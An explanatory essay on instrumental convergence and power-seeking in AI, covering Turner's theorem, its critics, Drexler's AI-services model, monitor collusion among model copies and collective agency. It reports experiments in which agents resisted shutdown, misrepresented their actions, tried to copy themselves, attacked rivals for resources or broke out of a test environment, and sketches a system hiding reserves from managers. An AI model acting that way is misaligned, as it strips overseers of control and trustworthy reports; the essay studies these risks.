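*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. In the smallest case, an agent can either shut down, which puts it in end state S, or stay on and then reach either of two other end states, A or B. Each end state has a reward, and the agent takes the route to the highest one.

Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal might draw the three rewards independently from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. So

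P(staying on is best) = P(A or B has the highest reward) = 2/3

If staying on leads to a choice of k end states instead of two, the probability is k/(k + 1). With 99 such states, it is 99%. The result comes entirely from the number of end states, so neither A nor B has to be attractive in itself.

The theorem covers the possible arrangements of any set of rewards among the states, whether or not the rewards were drawn independently. If the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six arrangements. S has the 3 in two of them, and A or B has it in the other four. Turner and his co-authors prove a general result. Roughly, if the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is best under at least as many arrangements as the second.

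They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the average reward that the agent could obtain if it acted as well as possible. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in S averages 1/2, while one that can settle in either A or B averages 2/3. (The figure matches the probability above for a simple reason. If the better of A and B is worth m, the chance that S is worth less is also m.)

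In the computer game Pac-Man, if a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one fixed state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. For most possible reward functions, the best long-run policy therefore avoids the ghost, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score and none needs to reward survival explicitly.

The assumptions are demanding. The number of states must be finite, and the agent must know which state it is in and act optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. For an agent that looks only one step ahead, having more options later has no value, and identically distributed rewards favour neither action. Finally, the theorem gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although developers try to pick good ones.

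Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal in complex settings, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also do not claim to understand formally when an agent that seeks power would take it from somebody else. An agent may keep its options open in ways that suit everyone. In another of their examples, a robot crossing a room tends to avoid breaking a vase, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

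### How much water the purchaser buys

The purchasing system at the water utility shows how a particular goal can lead to harm without any random draw of rewards. Its measure is the cost per thousand litres. Suppose that a shortage would force the utility to bring in emergency water for $1 million, and that the chance of one this year is 10%. The system can buy blocks of reserve water, each of which halves the remaining chance. Another block is worth buying when

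(reduction in the chance of a shortage) × $1,000,000 > price of the block

The first block lowers the chance from 10% to 5%, which is worth $50,000. The second is worth $25,000 and the third $12,500. If each block costs $20,000, the system buys two.

Now suppose that the water comes from an underground source that a village also uses, and that each block costs the villagers $25,000 in failed crops and dry wells. The inequality doesn't include their loss, so the system still buys the second block, which saves the utility $5,000 after the purchase price but costs the village five times as much. The system isn't hostile to the villagers, but its goal gives it a reason to take water they need.

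Designers could change the rule in at least two ways. They could have the system stop buying once the result is good enough, for example when the chance of a shortage falls below 3%. Or they could make it account for side effects by adding the village's $25,000 to the price of each block. The table shows how many blocks each version buys.

| Price of a block | Maximiser | Stops when the chance is below 3% | Charged for the village's loss |
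|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $5,000 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| $500 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The maximiser buys more water as the price falls. Bostrom argues similarly, on a cosmic scale, that once technology makes it very easy to gather more resources, even a tiny benefit justifies gathering them. He adds that agents without such technology, or with rivals of similar strength, may often find that more resources are not worth acquiring. A purchaser facing a high market price is in that position unless it can get water for almost nothing by exploiting a badly written contract or breaking into a supplier's computers.

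Stopping at "good enough" limits how much a system seeks, but Bostrom shows a weakness in this approach with a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. If the machine maximises the probability that it has succeeded, it will keep counting the paperclips and gathering resources for further checks, as long as checking uses up nothing it values. For the limit to work, the system must also be satisfied with a certain level of confidence. Even then, a system that accepts the first plan that is good enough may accept a harmful one, as in the table, where it still buys the second block.

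The system that is penalised for side effects does best here, but only because somebody knew about the village and set the right penalty for its loss. An effect that nobody lists carries no penalty. A broader approach would reward a system for preserving people's ability to act. Turner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents that maximised a human player's influence over the environment behaved helpfully, while agents that minimised it behaved as adversaries. A village with dry wells has fewer options, so a measure like this might register the harm even if no designer had thought of wells. It would still have to weigh the village's options against those of the utility's customers.

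The same arithmetic can give the purchaser a reason to deceive. If it predicts that the managers will sell off the reserves to balance the budget, hiding them lowers its expected costs. Whether it does so depends on whether it is able to, on what happens if they catch it, and on whether its training has given it any aversion to lying. (Confining the purchaser to a small, bounded task might remove the opportunity, and perhaps the reason too.)

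### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Critics of the argument often accept that power is useful but deny that much follows from this. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology on the way. So anyone who argues that an agent would pursue something has to show that it would help, and also weigh the drawbacks and risks of getting it against the alternatives.

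Gallow then asks what we can say about a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia can care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. In a single choice between any two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. For example, a Sia who loves calculating the digits of pi might want to get more computers for it, or might not want to stop calculating to get them.

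He does find three biases in larger or longer decisions. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Sia leans towards acts whose results are more certain. She also leans towards keeping her present desires, at least in many simple cases, and towards choices that leave her more options later. This last bias agrees with the small case of the theorem above, where two of the three plans ("shut down", "stay on and pick A" and "stay on and pick B") begin with staying on.

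But a bias towards further choices does not always favour survival. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, the bias makes her more likely to play Russian roulette. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People who pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

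There is some dispute about the bias towards keeping one's desires. Helena Ward and Jen Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's results seriously weaken the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome for an agent whose goals are unknown, but they do less to weaken arguments about systems whose goals we partly know. The purchaser's reason to take the village's water, for example, follows from its measure, the prices and the size of the risk, not from random desires. Gallow recommends more empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything.

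*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad likes money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for an existential catastrophe requires agents with almost no such restraint. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

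AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* raises two more doubts. The first is that a horse, which has goals of a sort, is probably more useful than one that single-mindedly optimised for something, so buyers may not want relentless AI either. The second is that corporations also pursue goals that differ from the public's, so anyone who expects disaster from AI on these grounds has to explain why companies haven't already caused one. One answer is that companies still depend on employees, customers and courts, though AI may change that.

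These objections apply mostly to the claim that a harmless goal can give a system a reason to threaten humanity. A motive, as defined at the start, only has to make some harm worthwhile, so the purchaser that empties a few wells already has one. It would take many more steps for that motive to lead to a threat to humanity.

### Random goals and trained systems

The theorem's main weakness as a forecast is perhaps that developers do not choose goals at random. Thorstad gives the example of a man deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. If he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange the values so that he favours a crime, but it doesn't make him more dangerous.

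He also describes a case in which counting states gives an odd result. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either adding Dreamland is an easy technical fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

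Turner and his co-authors can fairly reply that they proved a result about optimal policies across many goals and left trained systems to later work. But the argument about real systems then rests on how training goes wrong. Thorstad lists some examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. They rewarded another for the height of a red block's bottom face, hoping it would stack the block on a blue one, but it turned the red block upside down. A third learned to open chests with keys, but when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

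These failures show that a system can acquire a goal nobody intended, but not that the goal will come at the expense of everything people value. Thorstad notes that many of the failures involve very simple systems, and he thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes. When he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research.

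The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reached a similar view of language models in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The classic arguments date from a time when advanced machine learning was used to rank search results. Language models learn by imitating human text, so their goals in conversation look broadly human. They also became good at reasoning without becoming maximisers of anything obvious. Salib has also argued that an AI system might hesitate to build a more powerful successor because, like people now, it couldn't be sure that the successor would share its goals.

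Salib and Goldstein caution that training by reward might pull models away from human-like goals. Developers use it to train reasoning models on problems that can be checked automatically, such as those in mathematics. Google DeepMind trained AlphaZero in a similar way, and that program plays chess in a style quite unlike a human's. Such training is now a normal part of building agents, so the concern is more serious than it was in May 2025. Salib and Goldstein add that even successful imitation of humans offers limited comfort, since humans fight wars over scarce resources.

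### Experiments on single agents

A model that gives the right moral answer in conversation may act differently when it has a task and something to lose. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (August 2025) tested GPT-4o, the same model Thorstad consulted, in a simulated world. Two agents ran short of energy, and each could share energy or attack the other to take it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, in one case after apologising to the other agent.

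The result is fragile. The reported averages imply only six trials per condition, so 83.3% means five attacks, and there was only one when the instructions described the situation as a game. The other four models, including the smaller GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked under either description. All the models faced the same pressure of running out of energy, so what they had learned in training must account for much of the difference. This fits the critics' view that an instrumental reason need not lead to action, but one widely used model did act on such a reason.

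In another part of the study, agents were told to fetch treasure, sometimes through a lethal poison zone. Several models obeyed much less often when the route could kill them. An agent that dies on the way may not deliver the treasure, so the drop in obedience could as easily be sound reasoning about the task as a learned imitation of human fear.

Larger developers and testing groups have found related behaviour in more realistic settings. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) cites experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which agents acted to preserve themselves. Across the evidence it describes, agents have resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this to systems pursuing a goal when they have tools and are aware of their situation, not to a survival instinct.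 But the researchers set out to provoke such behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

An instrumental goal is also hard to distinguish from a confused reading of the instructions. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute about reports that agents had resisted shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda objected that the agents might have been responding to conflicting instructions. If one instruction says to finish the task and another says to allow a shutdown, an agent that carries on may simply have given priority to the wrong one. Researchers can test this by stating which instruction takes priority. If the resistance disappears, the agent probably had no strong goal of staying on. An operator who needed to switch it off before anyone clarified the instructions would still have had a problem.

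## Whether dividing work among specialists removes the motive

Most instrumental reasons depend on a goal that concerns future outcomes. Buying reserves improves the score of the water utility's purchasing system because the score covers a whole year. If the utility gave the system one order at a time and ended the task on delivery, a shortage next August would not affect its score.

The engineer Eric Drexler built a general account of advanced AI on this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He calls this account Comprehensive AI Services. A service is an AI system that performs a task and delivers the result. The collection of services is comprehensive because it includes the service of developing new ones, so anyone with a task that no existing system can do could order a system for it. The collection as a whole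 therefore has general intelligence, but no single system in it needs to, although each may be far better than any human at its own task.

Drexler's case rests on four claims: tasks come to an end, AI can progress without a self-improving agent, a group of agents doesn't have to act as a single agent, and different systems can check each other. If all four are true, a network could be extremely capable without any part of it having a motive to do harm.

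### Tasks that come to an end

Drexler writes that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In his example, Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and making it more intelligent would not give it one. He derives this from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Under that thesis, a superhuman system could have a very small goal, and such a system would only waste effort by gathering resources or protecting itself.

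He adds that pressure to do one task efficiently removes other abilities, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. If developers train a system to translate and penalise it for computing time, it should likewise lose any machinery for long-range planning.

How short does a task have to be? Suppose that a job takes L hours on one server. The system could first spend a hours getting hold of a second server, and then work twice as fast. This pays off when

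a + L/2 < L, that is, when L > 2a

If getting the server takes half an hour, it isn't worth doing for a ten-minute translation, but it is for any job longer than an hour. A more capable system might get the server in one minute, which would make it worthwhile even for a three-minute job. So a time limit removes the reason to seek an advantage only if the task is short compared with the time it takes to gain one, and this becomes harder to ensure as systems improve. Rohin Shah's summary of the report on LessWrong (2019) makes a similar exception for instrumental goals that help before the task reaches its limit. A rule against using a second server would work for jobs of any length if the system couldn't get around it.

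A task may also end quickly but leave something dangerous behind. In the discussion below Shah's summary, the commenter Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service stops once it has written the plan, but the time limit doesn't prevent the plan from being one that would cause human extinction or involve deceiving people who might interfere. Dai assumed that somebody in a hurry had dropped the requirement that people be able to read the plan, and had passed the plan straight to other machines. Shah replied that the instrumental goals would then be "one level up", in the plan rather than the planner. He felt that this was easier to deal with, partly because people could inspect the plan, but admitted that he couldn't really say why. *Tools want to become agents*, another LessWrong-style argument, adds that the best plan may well use the planner as an agent,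 since a capable AI is one of the most useful resources its controller has.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) doubts that people can divide complex work so neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it, and he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. Even if the parts are small, something has to combine them for new tasks, and this overseer would need broad knowledge and might have to follow a plan for a very long time.

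Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. Drexler describes choosing, configuring, monitoring and upgrading services as tasks that end, and in a later essay, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he treats being a generalist as one more specialised role. So they disagree about whether such an arrangement can compete with a less divided one. Ngo thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something competitive.

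Limiting a system's task doesn't guarantee limits on what it learns in training. Drexler correctly points out that rewards adjust a system during training and that the trained system need not seek them, but those adjustments can still leave it with tendencies that go beyond the task. Owain Evans, who runs the research group Truthful AI, highlights the finding that further training on something narrow can make a language model broadly misaligned. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that models tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and cites an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model was still working on its assigned task, so this isn't evidence of a goal that outlasts the task. But it does show a model crossing a limit on its resources, and Drexler relies on such limits as well as time limits.

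### Tools, agents and self-improvement

In an older scenario, one AI system repeatedly improves itself until it surpasses everyone else. Drexler agrees that AI can help improve AI, but he doesn't think this requires a single system. In his model, "recursive improvement is systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". Developing AI involves many separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. Different systems can do these tasks, and the results improve the tools for the next round. None of the systems has to rewrite itself or keep running for the process to continue.

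This is a convincing account of what is possible. But Drexler also claims that people would gain remarkably little from building a self-transforming agent, which is harder to defend. Critics argue that competition favours more autonomy at every stage, even if nobody sets out to build such an agent.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives the most detailed version of this argument. A tool works out which action scores best and shows the answer to a person, while an agent works it out and carries it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it suggests a route that the driver can ignore. Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If people take up a share h of the time and AI does the rest s times as fast as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

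1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people account for half the time a task takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. A high-frequency trading firm that accepted this delay would lose to one that didn't. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans were valuable at first, but from around 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, including misclicks.

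Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to compute. An agent that only reports its answer is in effect a tool, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, given enough experience to learn when acting helps.

Drexler accepts agents, and his services include agents with definite tasks. He expects people to hand AI fast tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields, but thinks they have little incentive to give up strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate advice. Ngo replies that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it. The company's AI systems might then merge into one whose goal is to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo,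 Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler himself gives a similar example, in which somebody connects a system trained by reward to the internet and has it maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet that a company's shares will fall and then crash a power grid. The goal of maximising money has no natural stopping point. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about how often people will set goals like this.

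Shah's doubt is instead about performance. He expected specialised services to come first, and a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. He based this on computer vision and language processing, where systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems assembled from parts.

Drexler has since accepted part of this. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could translate, summarise and write code. He now thinks general agents may be easier to develop than he had believed, and that people will probably develop them. He says he takes the importance of worries about agents for granted and meant to add to them, not dismiss them, but he still thinks they have too much influence on how people picture AI. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (November 2025), he traces our intuitions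 about intelligence to its earlier examples, all of which evolved. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observes that AI systems with many components have become dominant.

Drexler and Shah may both be right about current networks, since many of them use one general model in a large number of narrow roles.

### How small tasks can add up to an endless one

Drexler's argument about groups relies on the familiar result that "systems composed of rational agents need not maximize any utility function". A utility function gives each outcome a number, and Omohundro's fully consistent agent acts as if it were maximising such a function. A group need not act this way, even if every member does.

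Suppose three of the utility's systems vote on which reservoir to fill first. Forecasting ranks them North, East, South; purchasing ranks them East, South, North; and scheduling ranks them South, North, East. North then beats East, East beats South, and South beats North, each by two votes to one. No set of scores for the reservoirs can match these results, so the group is as inconsistent as Omohundro's traveller who keeps flying in circles, although each system's own ranking is consistent.

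But a group that need not act as one may still pursue something, and it can do so without a tidy utility function. Suppose that the utility takes Drexler's advice and gives its systems monthly tasks that end:

- Forecasting predicts next month's use from the latest meter readings.
- Purchasing buys that amount plus a 10% reserve.
- Scheduling fills the reservoirs, then clears out the unused reserve before the next delivery. Half of it goes to farms at a discount, and the rest runs into the river.
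- Repairs keeps the pumps working, and payments bills the customers.

Each system stops when it has finished. An ordinary program holds the standing target, a supply 10% above the forecast, and starts the next round of tasks each month. The meters count the farms' water as use, and the farms come to depend on it. If U is the amount used in a month, then

U next month = U + ½ × 0.1 × U = 1.05 U

A utility that starts by drawing 100 million litres of water a month would draw about 180 million a month after one year and nearly 1,900 million after five, if that much water were available. The village that shares the underground source would run out of water long before then.

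None of the five systems works towards this outcome, and none needs to remember the previous month. But the arrangement overcomes obstacles much as an agent would. If a supplier refuses an order, the program can start a new task to find another, and if a pump breaks, the repairs system is assigned to fix it. The village loses its water whether or not the arrangement as a whole counts as having a goal, which depends on the test used.

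Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", by analogy with the way plants grow towards light. He thinks that a whole economy tends towards better technology and more resources even without an agent that plans for them, and he warns against ascribing a will to it. The distinction matters for safety because the water loop doesn't anticipate that a manager might stop it, so it has no reason to hide its growth, whereas a single capable agent with the same aim might anticipate this and hide its growth.

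Whether a limit would break the loop depends on where the utility applies it.

| Limit | On each monthly task | On the whole arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Growth stops at the monthly cap, but buying continues | Buying stops when the money runs out, unless sales to farms refill the budget |
| End date | No effect, because another task follows | Buying stops on that date, unless one of the systems can extend it |
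| Human renewal | A manager sees an order 5% larger than the last one | A manager sees that use has grown by 80% in a year, and can refuse |

A total budget of 2,000 million litres, for instance, would run out in the fourteenth month. Households would still need water after that, so the managers will be tempted to automate the extension, which would add another handover to the loop. Having a person renew the budget is more promising if that person sees the overall growth and is free to refuse, although Branwen warns that people check a system less as they come to trust it. The simplest fix would be to leave the farms' surplus water out of the forecast, which would take almost no effort once somebody had noticed the loop.

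Drexler expected perverse interactions among services to be "a routine occurrence" that researchers would learn from, and he called for studies of how connected services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". Researchers can learn from such loops only if the early ones are small enough to survive and visible enough for someone to investigate.

### General ability in a patchwork

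Tomašev and colleagues start from a similar picture but are more worried by it. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, from December 2025, is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a coordinated group of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans routinely can.

Builders often create specialists without planning to combine them. The code and instructions they put around a model can improve its work in one field and make it worse in others. Shared communication standards then let agents with different strengths find each other and exchange work. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will have few connections and general ability will come later. If it costs almost nothing, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. A better coordinating program could even give the network general ability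 suddenly, with no improvement in any of the models.

People could be part of the network too. An agent can't always sign a contract, draw on established trust or move a box, so it might pay a person who can. That person may not know the wider purpose.

The hypothesis is about capability and doesn't give the patchwork a motive. But it makes Drexler's picture less reassuring, because developers usually test their own models, and there may be nobody testing the combination. A network could acquire general ability without anyone noticing, and then a person with a motive could use it, or a loop like the one at the utility could direct it. Tomašev and colleagues mostly propose rules for the markets in which agents would trade. They worry less about developers who deliberately build AGI from modules, since those developers would naturally think about safeguards.

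No one has yet shown that general ability will first emerge from a patchwork of specialised systems. The argument that it will relies partly on how uneven individual models were in 2025, when most could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Single models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so one model may become general before a patchwork does. There are still economic reasons to use cheap specialists, but many of them may be adapted versions of a few general models.

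### When the specialists are copies

Drexler writes that "diversity among AI systems is essential to providing independent checks". He favours an arrangement in which several systems propose answers and others criticise them, so that a single honest critic can expose a deceptive proposal. Collusion becomes harder as more systems are involved and as their histories, information and aims vary more. It is also harder if the systems can't observe most of each other's actions and keep no memory of earlier rounds. Under these conditions, adding systems that nobody fully trusts can make the whole network more trustworthy.

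An invented example shows how much depends on the variety. Suppose that each critic misses 10% of harmful plans. If five critics fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the same plan is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Now suppose that the critics are copies of one model, with a shared blind spot that covers 4% of harmful plans. Outside the blind spot each copy independently misses 6.25%, which keeps its overall rate at 10%. The chance that all five miss a plan is then

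0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625⁵ ≈ 0.04

This is about 4,000 times as high as before, and a thousand more copies would not bring it below 4%. Testing the critics one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each misses 10% in both cases.

Most current multi-agent systems use a single base model, so they are probably closer to the second calculation. Copies of the same model may also act together without colluding. If they share a tendency to approve a certain kind of plan, each can approve it independently, without sending a secret message that a monitor could intercept.

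Drexler answers that developers can make models differ through training and prompts, and can leave out memory and communication. Prompts alone seem a weak remedy, since assigned roles made little difference in Anthropic's game-writing experiment. Further training can change more, but even separate models may not be fully independent. Evans also highlights a finding that language models can pass traits to other models through hidden signals in data, even when the data are only simple numbers. This complicates Drexler's automated research, in which AI systems help to produce their successors.

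If the specialists are copies of one model, his argument for limits holds up better than his argument for mutual checks. A copy with ten minutes and a fixed budget has the same limits as a purpose-built specialist. But it keeps abilities that training for a single task would have removed, so the limits have to hold against a more capable system. Automated research still doesn't need one self-improving agent, though a flawed upgrade to the shared model could affect every worker at once. Copies in opposing roles can still compete, but if training has given all of them the same unintended goal, their instructions and separate information may be all that keeps them from pursuing it together.

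Checks from outside the family of copies are more independent. The utility could, for example, have a model from another developer review its purchases or have an engineer measure the water level in the village wells. It could also fit a mechanical valve that limits how much water the pumps can draw, whatever the five systems decide.

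## When a network counts as having a goal of its own

A mechanical valve can limit the harm a network does even if nobody knows what the network as a whole is working towards. But it is hard to predict what the network will do next without knowing that. Drexler was right that a group of agents need not act as one agent, but some groups do, and the views of individual members don't reliably show which ones.

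### A decision that most members reject

Suppose three agents monitor one of the water utility's pumping stations. Each judges whether there is a fault and whether a fault of that kind would be serious. The station should shut down only if both are true.

| | There is a fault | It is serious | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
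| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent applies the rule correctly, but the majority row violates it. If the vote-counting program counts only the votes on the two premises and then applies the rule, the station shuts down, although two of the three agents think it should keep running. If the program counts only the votes in the last column, the station keeps running, although a majority accepts each reason for shutting it down.

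The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call these the premise-driven and conclusion-driven approaches. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In one of the paper's examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They must decide whether the danger is serious, whether the measure would work and whether they can bear the loss. Each premise passes by two votes to one, but each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. A premise-driven group would approve something that none of its members supports.

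A better voting rule won't solve this in general. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all members and all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements that includes everything that follows from them.

People who build AI networks routinely give up one of these conditions, perhaps without noticing. If a coordinating agent has the final say, members are not treated equally, and if a pipeline settles the premises first, propositions are not treated equally. Copies of one model may agree so often that the problem rarely comes up. Builders can also require a larger majority. With k propositions, the group's judgements stay consistent if each proposition needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. Here k is 3, so a proposition needs more than two thirds, which in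 a group of three means everyone. On the votes in the table, the network would then reach no judgement about the fault, its seriousness or the shutdown.

A few lines of vote-counting code can therefore determine what the network does. Someone who tested each agent separately by asking whether the station should shut down would predict the wrong action for a premise-driven network, even if the test results were accurate.

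A network that keeps a log and has to stay consistent with its earlier decisions can move even further from its members' views. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, the earlier votes limit what it can decide, regardless of what its members would say if they started afresh.

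The voting example undermines the assumption that a network's attitudes must be those of most of its members. But the decision to shut down a pump is a single judgement, which doesn't show that the network has a goal or steers towards anything.

### Shared intentions and useful predictions

Many philosophers think that acting as a group requires something in the members' minds. People running around a field may make the same movements as people playing football. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, John Searle thinks the difference is that each player has an intention of the form "we intend to play football". In his 1990 essay *Collective Intentions and Actions* (Searle, 2010), he treats such intentions as basic and denies that they are a sum of individual ones. In his later work, Raimo Tuomela also declined to reduce them to individual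 intentions, but he did not regard them as basic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*.

Michael Bratman explains shared intentions in terms of individual ones. Two people share an intention to walk to the station if each intends that they walk there together, each intends that they do so through both their intentions and plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Strangers on a busy pavement also adjust their steps to each other, but *Planning Theory of Acting Together* distinguishes avoiding a collision from walking together.

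All three accounts require the members to have the joint activity in mind. The utility's payments system does not represent the forecasting system's goal, so the five systems share no intention in this sense. Language-model agents that post plans on a shared message board come closer, because their plans refer to one another's. These accounts seem right about teamwork, but someone who used them to look for danger might miss a network that reliably steers towards an outcome none of its members represents.

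The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on a system's behaviour rather than on what its members think. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes a strategy for prediction that he calls the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. In his view, any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way has beliefs and desires.

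This standard excludes some things, such as the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. One could describe the lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett rejects this description because everybody already knew what the lectern would do, so it adds no predictive power.

The stance also does not depend on the observer's ignorance. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Wall Street from physics alone. If they saw only particles, they would miss the fact that a stockbroker could have ordered the same 500 shares with many different finger movements, with the same effect on the market. Similarly, if any of forty identical agents in a network could have placed an order for water and the rest would have followed in the same way, a description of which agent sent which message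 leaves out the important fact that the outcome did not depend on which agent placed the order.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List applies ideas of this kind to organisations and machines. He takes an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. In his view, firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. He argues that social scientists cannot explain what such bodies do without treating them as agents, and that this gives a provisional reason to think they really are agents. A profit-maximising firm may even fit the economists' model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does.

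The argument does not apply to every collection of people. Pedestrians on a street are not an agent. Neither are workers on strike, although they coordinate and produce a joint effect. *Collective Wisdom* adds that a group agent needs an organisational structure for forming its judgements, such as a voting procedure or a deliberation protocol. In many AI networks, the code that routes messages and combines answers provides this structure.

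List disagrees with Dennett about what makes something an agent. List thinks it is having the three features, and he regards the success of the intentional stance only as good evidence of agency. The difference matters if a network has behaved like an agent in every test so far but has nothing inside it that works as a goal.

### A causal test for collective agency

Neither Dennett nor List gives a procedure for deciding a disputed case. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formulate the predictive approach mathematically. They treat a group as a collective agent when a model of it as a single rational agent successfully predicts what its members jointly do.

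The analysis begins with a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs in which arrows run from causes to effects. At the water utility, the purchaser's order is a decision, rainfall is a chance event and the cost of the water is a payoff. Each of these has a mechanism, the rule that produces it. The mechanism for rainfall is a set of probabilities. The mechanism for the order is the purchaser's policy, which specifies what to buy for everything the purchaser might observe.

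A policy is a best response to a utility function U if no other available policy has a higher expected utility, given all the other mechanisms:

chosen policy ∈ arg max E[U | s, c]

Here s runs over the available policies, and c, the context, stands for every other mechanism, including the policies of other agents. A decision-maker counts as an agent with utility U if its policy is a best response in every context, including contexts that never occur. If a supplier became unreliable, for example, the purchaser would have to switch to whichever policy was best under the new conditions. (Jørgensen and colleagues allow other standards of rationality, but mostly use this one.)

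Under this definition, even the rain and the lectern count as agents. If U is 7 whatever happens, every policy has an expected utility of 7, so every policy is a best response. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one that also responds differently to the same observations in at least two contexts, which the lectern never does.

The extra condition still admits some systems it should exclude. A system whose policy changed erratically between contexts would pass if U were constant. Anyone who claims a network is an agent therefore also has to name a utility function that predicts something and check the predictions.

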